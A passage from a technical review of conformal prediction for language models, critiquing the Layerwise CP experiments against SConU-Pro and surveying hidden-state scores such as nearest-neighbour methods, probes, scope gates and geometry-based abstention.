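| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.136 | 0.110 | 2.03 | 1.68 | 0.203 | 0.178 |
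| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.114 | 2.10 | 1.74 | 0.208 | 0.183 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.148 | 0.123 | 2.24 | 1.87 | 0.218 | 0.221 |
| Mean | 0.144 | 0.119 | 2.17 | 1.80 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

If both methods answered the same questions from the same pools, these results also imply that Layerwise CP produces smaller sets at equal coverage, because raising α until it missed as often as SConU-Pro could only make its sets smaller. This is the best evidence for the method. The increase in SSM for Vicuna-13B is too small to count against it.

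EMR fell by 0.025 or 0.026 for all five models, although they differ in size and come from three families. The usefulness of the early layers would probably vary more between models, so part of this improvement may come from something common to all five comparisons, such as the way the program counts refused questions.

Wang, Kuang and colleagues don't state which risk level these averages refer to, though they plot the same comparison at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If α was 0.1, both methods missed more often than the user allowed, but Layerwise CP came closer to the target. That would mean the internal score only partly corrects for a change of subject. If α was 0.2 or 0.3, both methods' average miss rates were comfortably below the target, so the change of subject may have done little damage.

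An average over pairs of subjects also hides the pairs with the worst miscoverage, which matter most to a user. If miscoverage were 0.02 for half of the pairs and 0.22 for the other half, the average would be 0.12, close to the reported value. Wang, Kuang and colleagues report that miscoverage fell for most pairs and that set size fell most on difficult transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, but they show results for individual pairs only as heatmaps. Their standard deviations, 0.007 to 0.009 for the EMR of Layerwise CP, measure variation between random trials, not how much the result would change with other questions or subjects.

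Wang, Kuang and colleagues use a bound from information theory to explain why smaller sets matter. It puts an upper limit on the uncertainty about the correct answer, given the question, and this limit depends partly on the logarithm of the set size. They offer the bound as an interpretation, not as proof that LI is superior. It relies on the coverage guarantee, so it applies to exchangeable questions but not to the cross-subject results, where the gains are largest.

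### Results within one dataset

The other comparisons calibrate and test on the same benchmark, with α = 0.3.

| Benchmark | Model | EMR, SConU-Pro | EMR, Layerwise CP | APSS, SConU-Pro | APSS, Layerwise CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.215 | 0.192 | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.209 | 0.187 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| CoQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.223 | 0.226 | 2.42 | 2.09 |
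| CoQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.221 | 2.36 | 2.03 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.232 | 0.226 | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| MedMCQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.227 | 0.221 | 1.64 | 1.58 |

An entropy-based baseline did worse than SConU-Pro throughout. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, the baseline had an EMR of 0.229 and an APSS of 2.46.

On CoQA, the sets became smaller while miscoverage rose slightly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average set shrank by 0.33 answers, and the share of questions with no correct answer in their set rose by 0.3 percentage points. That is about one additional miss for every 110 answers removed, so nearly all the answers that Layerwise CP left out were wrong or redundant.

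Answer sets for open questions may contain redundant answers. If the program counts two wordings of an answer separately, their different LI values can exclude one from the set, which reduces APSS without giving the user new information. In *SConU*, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.05 answers per set on TriviaQA and 1.04 on CoQA after the program removed responses with duplicate meanings. The SConU-Pro baseline in the new experiments averages 2.30 and 2.42. The gap could come from a different risk level or from a looser grouping rule that leaves some duplicates in the sets. Counting distinct meanings under a stricter rule would show how much of the reduction in APSS is useful.

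On MedMCQA, the advantage of Layerwise CP over SConU-Pro is 0.006, smaller than an unexplained difference of 0.016 between two tests of the same method, model, benchmark and risk level. At α = 0.3, Layerwise CP has an EMR of 0.226 for Qwen-2.5-7B in the comparison with SConU-Pro but 0.242 in a separate test of several risk levels. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the figures are 0.221 and 0.237. The comparison with SConU-Pro uses a calibration ratio of 0.35, and the other test may use a different one. Under the theorem, however, the split has almost no effect on average miscoverage with more than a thousand calibration questions.

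### Why is miscoverage below the target?

The separate test measured EMR at three risk levels on both multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Risk level α | EMR on MMLU-Pro | EMR on MedMCQA | Shortfall on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.169 | 0.171 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.058 |

Wang, Kuang and colleagues interpret these results as good calibration because miscoverage stays below the target and rises as the target rises. But an average miscoverage of 0.242 is too low for a target of 0.3, unless there are many ties. The method could have returned smaller sets and still met the target.

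Tied scores can cause a shortfall, and in Layerwise CP they can occur even when pools are not unanimous. In any multiple-choice pool, the answer with the highest LI has a rescaled LI of 1, so its F depends only on its frequency. With 20 samples, frequency has 20 possible values, so correct answers with the highest LI can have only 20 different scores. For ties to cause a shortfall of 0.058, at least 5.8 per cent of calibration questions would have to share the score at the threshold.

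Tied scores could explain the shortfall for one model, but the shortfalls are too regular for ties to be the whole explanation. At α = 0.3, the shortfalls lie between 0.050 and 0.073 for all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Groups of tied scores would vary in size and position between models, so some thresholds should fall near the edge of a group and produce almost no shortfall. The baselines also fall short. At α = 0.3 on MedMCQA, the entropy baseline had an EMR of 0.246 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.240 with LLaMA-3.1-8B. The cause is therefore probably a part of the experiment that all the methods share.

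The program may keep calibration questions with no correct answer in the pool while leaving such questions out of the test, but that wouldn't explain all three MedMCQA averages. If φ is the share of all pools with no correct answer, miscoverage on the remaining test questions would be (α − φ)/(1 − φ). Matching the averages requires φ to be 1.2 per cent at α = 0.1, 3.5 per cent at 0.2 and 7.7 per cent at 0.3, but φ doesn't depend on α.

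A filter like SConU's would fit the results better. Suppose the program refuses the most uncertain share α of test questions and leaves the threshold unchanged. To produce the MedMCQA averages, miscoverage among the refused questions would then have to be 20, 32 and 44 per cent at the three levels, compared with 10, 20 and 30 per cent among all questions. These rates are plausible for unusually uncertain questions. However, the published algorithm for Layerwise CP doesn't include such a filter.

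### Miscoverage below the sampling floor

The result for Qwen-2.5-14B on MedMCQA raises a more serious problem. Layerwise CP had an EMR of 0.085 at α = 0.1, but in *SConU*, Wang and colleagues found a sampling floor of 0.334 for the same model and benchmark, meaning that about a third of the pools contained no correct answer.

SConU used 3,967 MedMCQA questions. If half of them are for testing, a floor of 0.334 implies about 660 misses, while an EMR of 0.085 implies about 170. No score can remove the difference of about 490 misses, because a score only affects which sampled answers are kept. With that floor, the thresholds at α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would all be infinite, and the procedure would return the whole pool. Miscoverage would be about 0.33 at all three levels, but the reported values are 0.085, 0.164 and 0.234.

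The floor of 0.334 comes from pools of ten responses, but Layerwise CP uses 20. If a question's pool fails with probability r after ten draws, it fails with probability r² after 20. The average of r² is never smaller than the square of the average of r, so at least 0.334², or 11.2 per cent, of the larger pools would fail, which is still more than 8.5 per cent. The rate would be as low as 11.2 per cent only if every question had the same chance of failure.

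The real improvement from doubling the samples would probably be much smaller. With the frequency score at α = 0.34, just above the floor, SConU's sets should contain nearly every sampled answer. Sets with one answer missed the correct one 33.9 per cent of the time, and sets with two missed it 28.7 per cent of the time. For overall miscoverage to reach the floor, about nine in ten sets must have contained a single answer. Most pools therefore seem to have been unanimous, and further draws would usually repeat the same letter. LI would also have nothing to rank in the unanimous pools.

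The two results can both be correct only if something else differed, such as the questions, the prompt or the rule for counting a pool. If Wang, Kuang and colleagues kept failed pools in the calibration set but excluded them from the measured EMR, the true miscoverage at a floor of 0.334 would be about 39 per cent of all questions (0.334 + 0.666 × 0.085). Adding the unsampled letters as candidates would also avoid the floor, but their algorithm builds sets only from sampled answers.

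Another possibility is that the figures from Wang, Kuang and colleagues measure the share of failed pools. When Wang and colleagues used calibration to choose the number of samples in *SConU*, these shares for LLaMA-3.1 on MedMCQA were 0.086, 0.170 and 0.277, against acceptable shares β of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Wang, Kuang and colleagues also use β for the risk level in their test of three levels, and their values for LLaMA-3.1-8B are 0.088, 0.168 and 0.237. If these values came from a similar experiment, a fixed sampling floor would not apply, but the results would describe the pools, not the ranking by LI. The paper describes the values as miscoverage of the prediction sets, so this is a conjecture that could be checked against the code or logs.

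The MMLU-Pro results don't contradict SConU's floors in the same way. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the highest floor for any subject was 0.272, and Layerwise CP's average EMR at α = 0.1 was 0.086. If all 14 subjects count about equally, the other 13 would need an average EMR of at most 0.072, which is possible.

### Questions that SConU-Pro refuses

SConU-Pro can refuse a question, which Layerwise CP never does. Wang, Kuang and colleagues do not say how refusals count toward EMR and APSS. The way they are counted can change SConU-Pro's results by more than the differences between the two methods.

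Suppose SConU-Pro answers 80 of 100 questions. Its answer sets contain 1.5 answers on average, and 8 of the sets contain no correct answer. The pools for the 20 refused questions contain 5 answers on average, and 4 of these pools contain no correct answer.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | EMR | APSS |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Counted as empty sets | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| Counted as sets with the whole pool | 0.12 | 2.2 |

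Leaving out the refusals favours SConU-Pro, because the remaining questions tend to be easier. If they were left out, Layerwise CP's advantage on the same questions would be larger than the published one. If refusals were handled in either of the other two ways, part of the published advantage could come from penalising them, in one case through EMR and in the other mainly through set size.

The baseline also looks different from SConU-Pro in its original tests. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, SConU-Pro originally returned one-answer sets with few misses for some calibration subjects, but in the new experiments it has an average EMR of 0.140 and 2.10 answers per set. Averaging over all calibration subjects explains some of the difference. A lower α could explain more, since it raises the threshold and lowers the significance level for refusals. But without the risk level and the number of refusals, a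 reader can't tell whether the baseline performed as intended.

Giving each method the same number of refusals wouldn't make the comparison fair, because different measures of uncertainty select different questions to refuse and could leave very different tests. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures using Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a science benchmark. Two of them were semantic entropy and the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The 10 per cent of questions that each of these two ranked as most uncertain had a Jaccard similarity of 0.080, so the two lists shared about 15 per cent of their questions.

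### Which part of the method produces the gain

SConU-Pro and Layerwise CP differ in both their scores and how they treat unusual questions. Even if refusals had no effect, the gain could be attributed only to the whole score, which combines answer frequency with LI. LI includes a last-layer term that can be computed without access to hidden states. No published comparison separates the effects of these parts.

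*SConU* reports a partial breakdown for output-level scores. On MedMCQA with ten samples and no refusals, SSM was 0.358 for option probability alone, 0.357 for an equal mixture of probability and frequency, and 0.354 for frequency alone. Changing the score made almost no difference, but α was so close to the floor that the sets could differ only slightly. A fair test of LI needs a risk level well above the floor and enough pools that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

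No one appears to have independently replicated the LI results as of October 2026. The closest later work, *IntroConformal* (2026), applies conformal prediction to factual claims made by vision-language models. One of its scores measures the similarity between hidden states in middle and final layers, so its results don't test LI.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would sample each pool of answers once and compute every score on the same pools. All methods would use the same conformal procedure with no refusals, the same grouping of answers and the same rule for unanimous pools. Comparing the following scores would then distinguish the possible sources of the gain.

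| Score | What it tests |
|---|---|
| LI and frequency | The full method |
| Frequency alone | Whether LI adds anything |
| LI alone | Whether the method needs frequency |
| Last-layer term alone | Whether LI ranks answers better than its output-level part |
| Last-layer term and frequency | Whether earlier layers improve the full method |
| Answer probability and frequency | Whether subtracting the no-question baseline helps |

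If the last-layer term with frequency performed as well as LI with frequency, the hidden states would be unnecessary. If both beat answer probability with frequency, the benefit would come from subtracting the model's prediction without the question.

Each calibration–test pair needs two measurements, because stability and ranking are separate properties. The first is miscoverage at the threshold from the calibration subject, which shows how well the threshold transfers. The second is set size at equal coverage, which shows how well each score ranks answers. To measure it, the researcher uses the test labels to adjust each score's threshold until all the scores have the same EMR, and then compares APSS. Random tie-breaking would allow the EMRs to match exactly. These adjusted thresholds can't be used in deployment, where the labels aren't available.

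Suppose that after a change of subject, one score has miscoverage of 0.20 with 1.5 answers per set, and a second has miscoverage of 0.12 with 2.0 answers per set. The first score may rank answers just as well but have a threshold that is too low for the new subject. If raising that threshold until miscoverage falls to 0.12 gives 1.8 answers per set, the first score ranks answers better, and the second score's only advantage is that its threshold is more stable across subjects. A different remedy would then make sense, such as reweighting the calibration questions for the first score.

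The results should cover every pair of subjects, including those where calibration and test questions come from the same subject. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend reporting matched calibration alongside the effects of a mismatch. With 500 calibration and 500 test questions, chance alone gives miscoverage a standard deviation of about 0.025 at α = 0.2, so a few pairs will exceed the target even without a shift. The pairs also share questions and subjects. Resampling whole questions, with all their responses, would estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two scores better than repeated random splits would.

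Every table should state α and the share of pools with no correct answer, because that share limits what any score can achieve. Reporting mixed pools separately would also help, since LI can change the ranking only when a pool contains at least two answers. Chen and colleagues recommend testing uncertainty measures on cases where the model is confidently wrong. LI could help there only if the correct answer appears at least once or twice in a pool where a wrong answer has a large majority. For open questions, experiments should also vary the rule for marking answers, because the ranking of uncertainty measures can change with how similar an answer must be to the reference to count as correct.

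Wang, Kuang and colleagues present Layerwise CP as a response to any mismatch between calibration and deployment, but their cross-domain experiments change only the subject matter. A change of temperature would be an informative second test. If the program always computes LI at one temperature, a new sampling temperature leaves the LI of a given response unchanged. It does change the responses in the pool, which changes the frequencies and the minimum and maximum used for rescaling. Layerwise CP might therefore lose less coverage than LAC did in the audit by Doula and Mühlhäuser, but this would have to be measured. Quantization would be a harder test because it alters the hidden states. A comparison with DS-CP, using the same scores, would show whether changing the score helps more than changing the weights.

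Most of the work could use existing records. The SConU code is public, so other researchers can rerun the baseline and count its refusals. If the Layerwise CP runs saved I_ℓ at every layer for every response, researchers could compare LI, the last layer and frequency without running the language models again. Without those records, a new run on MMLU-Pro would be easy to score because each answer is a single letter.

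## Other conformal scores built on internal representations

LI is one of several scores that researchers have computed from hidden states and combined with a conformal threshold. Most of the others come from a trained classifier or from distances between hidden states. Many of the methods that use them don't produce a set of answers, so their guarantees mean something different.

Suppose a bank runs an assistant for its customers. A prediction set gives the customer several candidate answers and contains a correct one with probability at least 1 − α. An abstention rule either releases or withholds the model's single answer, so the bank wants to know how often the assistant answers and how often the released answers are correct. A flag uses the question alone, usually before the model has written anything, to mark requests unlike the calibration questions, such as one about medicine. The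 conformal guarantee for a flag limits how often it rejects ordinary banking questions. It doesn't guarantee that the flag will catch medical questions, because the calibration data included none.

### Nearest neighbours in the layers

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) computes a conformal score from the hidden layers of a trained classifier. The method stores each layer's output for the training examples, then finds the k closest training examples to a new input at every layer. The nonconformity score for a label is the number of these neighbours that have a different label, so a higher score means the label is more doubtful.

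Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into sport, business and politics, and the method takes five neighbours at each of three layers. Of the 15 neighbours, 12 are sport, two are business and one is politics. Each label's score is the number of neighbours with a different label, which gives 3 for sport, 13 for business and 14 for politics. If 19 of 99 calibration articles have a score of at least 3, sport has a p-value of 20/100 = 0.20. If four have a score of at least 13, business has a p-value of 0.05, and the p-value for politics is at most 0.05. At α = 0.1, the prediction set is {sport}.

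The highest p-value, here 0.20, is the input's credibility. Low credibility means that no label fits well, so the same score can also flag unusual inputs. According to *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), the method was meant to detect adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool the classifier. Such inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their credibility will be low.

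Searching every layer takes a lot of computation and memory. CONFINE, a 2025 method by Huang and co-authors, uses a single layer and replaces the count with a ratio of distances:

A(x, y) = (average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours with label y) / (average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours with other labels).

If the distances are 0.10 and 0.40, the score is 0.25 and the label fits well. The ratio adjusts for inputs whose distances are all larger or smaller than usual. But an input close to both groups, at distances of 0.10 and 0.11, gets the same score as one far from both, at 0.80 and 0.88. The score therefore loses information about how unfamiliar an input is, much as Layerwise CP does when it rescales LI within each pool.

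Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, adapted CONFINE to language models that classify text. Their version, CONFIDE, uses either the hidden state of a summary token at the start of the input or the hidden states of all tokens joined into one vector. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa models with 4 to 355 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned for tasks such as answering yes/no questions about a passage.

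CONFIDE takes neighbours only from training examples that the classifier labelled correctly. The calibration set keeps its misclassified examples because removing them would break exchangeability, as removing failed pools does for sampled answers. If the program compares each score only with the scores of calibration examples that have the same label, coverage is at least 1 − α for each label.

CONFIDE can also choose a single label, the one with the highest p-value. For the smallest model, this raised accuracy by up to 4.09 percentage points over the usual choice from the output probabilities. Vellore and Jha measure set size by correct efficiency, which is 1 minus the average share of the possible labels in a set, counting only sets that contain the correct label. CONFIDE's correct efficiency was up to 5.40 per cent higher than with output probabilities. If this means percentage points,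 these sets contained about 0.11 fewer labels on average in a two-label task. Both figures are the best among many combinations of model and task. Vellore and Jha also report that early and intermediate layers often gave better-calibrated results. This agrees with the hypothesis behind Layerwise CP, but they tested small fine-tuned classifiers.

These methods need a fixed list of labels with many examples of each, so they can't score "David Seville" as an answer to an open question. They also make little sense for option letters, since questions whose correct answer is B have nothing else in common. A program could instead label each question–answer pair as correct or incorrect. Most trained probes of answer reliability use this approach.

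### Why a probe needs its own training data

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the probe predicts correctness, its probability can serve as the reliability score F. The coverage theorem applies as long as the team finishes training the probe before calibrating the threshold.

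Tuning any score on the calibration questions lowers coverage, and the loss can be severe with a probe. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives a linear probe enough weights to fit the labels of 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Suppose the probe gives every correct answer in its training data a probability of at least 0.99, but does so for only 60 per cent of correct answers to new questions. A threshold calibrated on the training data would admit only answers with a probability of at least 0.99, so coverage on new questions would be at most 60 per cent, whatever the target.

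Nearest-neighbour scores have the same problem, but more severely. If the calibration examples are also in the stored training data, each one's nearest neighbour is itself, at a distance of zero. With k = 1, every calibration score in CONFINE would be zero, and the prediction set for a new input would include hardly any labels.

The guarantee holds even if the training questions don't resemble the users' questions. A team can train a probe on public history questions, calibrate it on a few hundred labelled physics questions and deploy it on physics. Coverage will still be at least 1 − α, but a poor match between the training data and physics will make the prediction sets large.

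### Predicting what the model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer before it had written its reasoning. The probes' input was the hidden state of the last input token at layer 18 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. If the probe was confident enough, the program returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise the model answered as usual.

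The program sets the cutoff at the lowest confidence above which at least 90 per cent of the probe's predictions on a validation set are right. This cutoff differs from the conformal quantile that Ashok and May describe in their background section, and the coverage theorem doesn't apply to it. Suppose only ten validation questions lie above a high cutoff, and the probe is right on nine of them. A probe with a true accuracy of 75 per cent would do at least that well about 24 per cent of the time. Searching through many cutoffs makes a lucky result like this more likely.

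Across 27 text-classification datasets, the method cut computation by 65 per cent on average. Accuracy rose slightly on average and fell by at most 1.34 percentage points on any dataset. Ashok and May also tested multiple-choice and sentiment datasets that they had left out of training and calibration. On these, the probe skipped the reasoning more often, which cut computation by 81 per cent on average, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

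The same approach can predict whether a model will refuse. The probes made a confident prediction for 83 per cent of requests in a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but for only 15 per cent of questions in one set that mixed answerable and unanswerable ones. In both cases, over 90 per cent of the confident predictions were right. When the probes predicted whether the output would follow a required format, accuracy on one dataset was 84 per cent, below the target of 90.

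These probes failed to predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Ashok and May explain that this requires knowledge the model doesn't have. A hidden state can show that the model settled on option B early without showing that B is wrong. Their results therefore support using hidden states to forecast a model's behaviour, but not to score the reliability of its answers. Other researchers have predicted correctness more successfully by reading the hidden states while the model writes its answer.

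### Rejecting requests outside a service's scope

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe to flag requests that a service does not support. The probe takes the hidden state of the request's last token as input and gives less familiar requests higher scores. Li and colleagues train one probe per layer on supported requests and one representative source of unsupported ones, then keep the probe that best separates the two on further data.

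They then set the threshold using M separate calibration requests, all of them supported. If ε is the permitted share of false rejections, the gate rejects a supported request with probability at most ε + 1/(M + 1). No similar limit applies to the share of unsupported requests it lets through.

In the first test, on LLaMA-2-7B, the probe beat detectors based on the final layer or the output in four of five settings. One test set was Banking77, a collection of customers' banking questions that Li and colleagues divided by topic. The probe separated supported from unsupported requests there with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.671 for the best standard detector. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one supported and one unsupported request, that a score puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.

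A second test compared ways of reading the selected layer in several models. The table shows results for the linear probe and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state lies from the average supported request, relative to the usual variation in each direction.

| Requests in the test | AUROC, probe | Rejected, probe | AUROC, distance | Rejected, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation text sent to a film-review service | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
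| Sentence-inference task sent to a news-topic service | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Banking questions sent to a travel service | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Unsupported banking topics | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| Reworded supported banking questions | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Ordinary supported requests | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

On the banking topics, the AUROC was 0.958 in the first test but 0.45 in the second, which is worse than chance. The unsupported requests used for training may explain the difference. A probe trained on requests like those in the test only has to recognise similar ones, but a probe trained on other requests may have learned a distinction that doesn't help here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method's power depends on how representative these training requests are.

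A good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. For the news-topic service, distance ranked 84 per cent of pairs correctly but rejected none of the unsupported requests. These requests were apparently less familiar than most supported ones, but not less familiar than the most unusual few per cent of supported requests, which determine the threshold.

When another language model reworded 500 supported questions without changing what the customer wanted, the distance score rejected all of them. The limit on false rejections didn't apply because the reworded questions weren't exchangeable with the calibration questions. Hidden states can therefore react strongly to changes in wording that don't affect whether the model can answer.

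SCOPE also checks a stream of requests for a lasting change. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by one factor after each rejection and another after each acceptance. With a baseline rejection rate of 5 per cent and an assumed rate of 50 per cent after a change, the factors are 0.50/0.05 = 10 and 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. Two rejections at the start raise the value to 100, while one rejection in the first ten requests leaves it at 0.03. If the true rejection rate never exceeds the baseline, the probability that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, so an operator can check it after every request.

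The gate's true false-rejection rate varies from one calibration set to another. With ε = 0.05 and 100 calibration requests, the baseline is about 6 per cent, and there is about a 28 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds it. If it does, the 5 per cent limit on false alarms isn't assured, so a cautious operator would set the baseline a little higher.

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues flag unfamiliar inputs to specialised models, such as medical ones, by switching off random parts of the model at several layers and measuring how much of this it tolerates. They expect it to tolerate more on familiar inputs. Their conformal guarantee again limits only false alarms.

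### Abstaining on the basis of hidden-state geometry

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention*, Xu and colleagues use hidden states to decide whether to release a single answer. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Xu and colleagues assume that the feed-forward steps hold most of the model's factual knowledge. If so, an answer should be more reliable when these steps contribute strongly to the hidden state and change its direction.

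At each layer, the method measures the size of the layer's contribution, the angle through which the hidden state turns, and how closely it points in the average direction for correct and for incorrect answers. The angle matters because turning a hidden state can change which output token ranks first, while lengthening it leaves the ranking unchanged. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 252 numbers per token. A trained calibrator compares them with those of earlier correct and incorrect answers and adjusts the token's probability. The method then combines the adjusted probabilities into an uncertainty score u for the answer.

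The threshold is the usual conformal quantile, but it is computed from the uncertainty of the model's own answers to the calibration questions, whether right or wrong. The model therefore answers a new question with probability at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions. The guarantee covers only how often the model answers, so it holds even for a model that is always wrong.

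To bound accuracy, Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Here c is the number of calibration questions that the model got right, and 1 − β is approximately the share of those that fall below the threshold. Suppose the model is right on 500 of 1,000 calibration questions, and at α = 0.5 it answers 501 of the 1,000 and gets 400 of those right. The bound is (400/501) × 0.5/0.501, or 79.7 per cent, just below the measured accuracy of 400/501, or 79.8 per cent. With 501 answers, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. The derivation also treats c/n as the model's true accuracy, when it is only an estimate. A team that needs a firm minimum should subtract a margin for sampling error.

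The method averaged 75.0 per cent accuracy on answered questions across six datasets. For Gemma-3-4B, its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 and averaged 0.79. Unadjusted perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities, averaged 0.66. The method's advantage over the best of the other eight methods was 0.16 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but 0.01 on CommonsenseQA.

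The calibrator had a large data advantage over most of the other methods in this comparison, which need no labelled answers. Half of each dataset supplied the reference answers and another 30 per cent trained the calibrator, leaving 10 per cent each for calibration and testing. Each test used data from only one dataset, so the results don't show whether the geometry remains useful on questions from a different dataset.

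### Probes on a new dataset

Orgad and co-authors (2024) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) cite that work in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* for the finding that such probes often transfer poorly to other datasets and tasks. They suspected that a probe with thousands of inputs learns details specific to its training data, so they gave the classifier a smaller, more structured summary of the layers.

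Their method turns the hidden state at each layer into a probability distribution over its own components, without using the output head. For every pair of layers, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one distribution to the other. A model with 32 layers gives a map of 1,024 numbers showing how much its layers differ, compared with 4,096 in a single hidden state. A set of decision trees learns to predict from this map whether the answer is correct.

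Badash and colleagues compared the maps with linear probes on three models. Their first metric is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the answers with the highest uncertainty are mostly errors. The second is 1 minus the Brier loss, where the loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). The table gives the maps' advantage over the probes in percentage points.

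| Model | AUPRC, same dataset | AUPRC, new dataset | Brier, same dataset | Brier, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 | +4.88 | +21.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 | +1.52 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 | +3.38 | +4.28 |

The maps ranked answers slightly worse than the probes on the training dataset and slightly better on new ones. For Llama, the maps' advantage on new datasets is far larger in Brier score than in AUPRC, so most of the Brier advantage probably comes from the size of the predicted probabilities rather than from better ranking. A probe might give typical correct answers a probability of 0.8 on one dataset and 0.3 on another while still ranking them above the incorrect ones. A conformal threshold set on the first dataset would then exclude many correct answers on the second.

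It is unknown whether the maps avoid such jumps well enough. The averages are differences between two methods, so they don't show how well either did on new datasets. Badash and colleagues also did not apply a conformal threshold. In another test, they trained the same classifiers on the full-precision Qwen3-14B and used them to predict correctness for a version stored in a 4-bit format.

| Metric and method | Math | MMLU | Movies | WinoBias | WinoGrande | Mean |
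|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC, maps | 0.939 | 0.730 | 0.960 | 0.915 | 0.555 | 0.820 |
| AUPRC, probes | 0.903 | 0.659 | 0.973 | 0.917 | 0.549 | 0.800 |
| 1 − Brier loss, maps | 0.245 | 0.406 | 0.184 | 0.376 | 0.641 | 0.370 |
| 1 − Brier loss, probes | 0.044 | 0.174 | 0.454 | 0.309 | 0.603 | 0.317 |

The maps had a higher AUPRC on three of the five datasets, and most of the average gain of 1.94 points came from MMLU. Badash and colleagues describe the maps as robust to quantization, but the Brier results don't support this. Predicting 0.5 for every answer would score 0.75, about twice the maps' mean of 0.370. If the table mistakenly reports the ordinary loss, where lower is better, 0.370 would still be worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, and the probes would be the better method. Either way, the predicted probabilities were badly wrong in the 4-bit format. A threshold calibrated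 at full precision could easily fail on such scores, even if quantization mostly preserved their order.

### Structured features and output probabilities

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input under the same conditions, using seven datasets that covered short answers, yes/no verification and multiple choice. When trained and tested on the same dataset, linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, and they reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled examples.

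All the probes did worse on other datasets, especially when the type of question also changed. Raw hidden states lost much of their advantage. Features that summarise the spread of the hidden states kept more of their performance, which fits the results of Badash and colleagues. Larger probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

The list of the ten highest output probabilities also transferred well, and it comes entirely from the output. A compact summary may therefore matter more than access to the hidden states. This weakens the case for internal scores under shift, because a fair comparison would have to train the same kind of classifier on the output probabilities.

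Srey and colleagues also applied probes trained on the seven datasets to factual claims in longer texts about subjects such as people, books and cities. With Qwen-3-8B, structured probes were among the best methods on average. With Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, methods that needed no training, including simple output scores, often matched or beat the structured probes. Some features performed close to chance in some subject areas.

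In a further test, they passed the claims through a different model and applied probes trained on that model's hidden states. They conclude that the estimator may not need to share the generator's architecture. If so, part of what a probe detects is how plausible language models in general would rate a claim, rather than the original model's uncertainty about it. This would help customers without white-box access, but a false claim that most models rate as plausible could pass undetected.

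*DUD* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Qwen2.5-7B. Its probe uses the updates inside the model. When trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on another, the probe was competitive with one trained on the target dataset, though results varied somewhat when the training data came from SQuAD. All the datasets consist of factual questions, so the change was milder than the one from multiple choice to long texts.

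None of these transfer tests measured coverage with a threshold carried over from the old dataset; AUROC and AUPRC measure only ranking. LI, as Kim and colleagues designed it, needs no training, so it can't overfit to one dataset's labels the way a probe can, but its distribution can still change with the subject.

If a team can label a few hundred questions from the new subject, it is safest to leave an existing probe unchanged and use the labels for calibration. With 200 labelled questions at α = 0.1, coverage will typically be within about two percentage points of 90 per cent. Retraining the probe on half the labels might give smaller sets, but it would leave only 100 questions for setting the threshold.
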